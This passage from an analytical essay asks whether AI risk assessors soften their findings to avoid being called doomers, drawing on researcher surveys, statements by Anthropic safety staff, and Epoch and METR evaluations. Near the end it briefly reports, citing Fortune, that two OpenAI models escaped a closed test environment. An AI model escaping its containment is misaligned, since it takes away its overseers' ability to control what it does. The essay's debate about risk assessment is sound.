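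The predictions were often badly wrong. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that larger models could solve real-world problems, and how many thought benchmark tests were useful. They underestimated support for older ideas, such as the importance of linguistic structure. Respondents split almost evenly on whether language models understand language and on the importance of artificial general intelligence.

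AI researchers can misjudge one another's views, but the error they made in 2022 is awkward for the seepage hypothesis. Those who doubted that scale would solve everything were more numerous than they realized. If anyone kept quiet for fear of being outnumbered, it was more likely the doubters than the researchers who expected rapid progress. Even a majority's real opinion is no guide to the truth, since developments over the next few years fit the belief in scale that respondents wrongly attributed to their colleagues better than the doubts they held themselves.

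Michael and colleagues surveyed one branch of the field, and their results are more than four years old. Newer surveys have mostly asked AI researchers for forecasts. In the best known, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the version of the question. None of the prominent newer surveys seems to have asked researchers what they thought their colleagues would say about such risks, which is needed to measure pluralistic ignorance.

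Critics have said the survey's own framing was biased. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts had taken money from Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers suspected the movement of influencing the questions on extinction. Katja Grace, who led the research, answered that it was important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned, and that at least one survey should ask. The complaint reverses the seepage hypothesis, because the suspected influence comes from people alarmed about AI rather than from contrarians. The range from 38% to 51% gives the complaint some support, since wording clearly affected the answers. But attributing the concern itself to the questions would require evidence that other wordings produce far lower numbers.

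Public letters may have reduced the problem since then. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a request for help in pacing AI development, so researchers who see it know that worry is not a fringe position. Climate scientists who privately disliked the word "hiatus" had no similar list of colleagues who shared their view.

### Who speaks openly

Statements by Anthropic researchers in September 2026 are evidence against the idea that accusations of doomerism have silenced the people who judge AI's dangers. After Coxon resigned from the company, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Fortune, he also said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported Coxon's account,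 which Benton called "broadly accurate".

The people who made these blunt statements have a lot to lose, but they are not typical assessors. Their chief executive also warns about AI, so they risk less at work than a civil servant in Washington would. They also posted on social media as individuals, so they didn't have to agree on the text with a hundred colleagues and thirty governments.

In interviews Bengio speaks of "huge dangers", while the report he chairs sets out opposing views without choosing between them and carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent his opinion. This difference may only reflect his job as chair, but it still shows that what an expert believes can differ from what an expert group will sign. If every contributor gave a private estimate of the risk, researchers could compare the median estimate with the published wording. A large gap would not prove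 that accusations caused it, since groups tend to prefer undramatic conclusions anyway.

Other well-known people who worry about AI have not retreated either. For *MIT Technology Review*'s "Hype Correction" stories, a journalist interviewed Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and others about why they were still concerned. He described the interviews in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. The title shows in a small way how a hostile word can become ordinary. The writer takes these people seriously but calls them "doomers" because everyone knows what it means, as climate scientists did when they called a decade of slower warming a "pause". But he is a reporter, not an assessor, and the people he interviewed had not changed their conclusions.

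There is much less evidence of self-censorship. The most direct is Coxon's impression that senior people "couch their phrasing" in public. No survey seems to have asked staff at the government institutes or at METR whether they have softened a finding to avoid ridicule. Hinton and Bengio's willingness to speak out doesn't show whether junior evaluators do the same, because a Turing Award gives them a security that someone on a short contract lacks.

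### Cautious findings that may be correct

Assessors who report that AI is less capable than people think may be trying to avoid accusations of hype, or they may have measured it accurately. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and in research tasks they struggled to pick out the important findings.

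Nothing about Epoch's evaluation looks defensive. Epoch's staff know what good work on these tasks looks like, and they graded the results by hand. They reported that no model met the employee standard, but also that the best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82% against it. Those two results leave very different impressions of the same experiment. They also reported that two of the models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The results would look like seepage only if Epoch had raised its standard as the models approached it, or had left out the tasks on which they did well.

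METR's record supports the same conclusion about an organisation whose critics call it alarmist. It found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, a figure often cited by people who expect rapid change. In 2025 it also found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI on complex tasks while believing that it had speeded them up, a result sceptics often cite. An evaluator that shaped its findings to please one set of critics would probably not have published both.

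Even accurate assessments will often turn out too mild, because AI changes while people are reading them. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, their figure of half an hour would be about four times too low by early 2027, when a third edition might appear. This would be true even if they had measured everything perfectly and had no fear of critics.

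Familiarity may add to this. Members of Bengio's team observed in Transformer that abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become footnotes in product updates. Assessors who no longer find an ability remarkable may describe it in flatter language, which a reader comparing editions could mistake for timidity.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible" and that AI systems did not consistently show worrying abilities outside the laboratory. Within months, two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment, according to Fortune. The reported escape falls far short of humanity losing control, but it makes the earlier statements look complacent. They were defensive only if they were too mild given what researchers already knew in November 2025.
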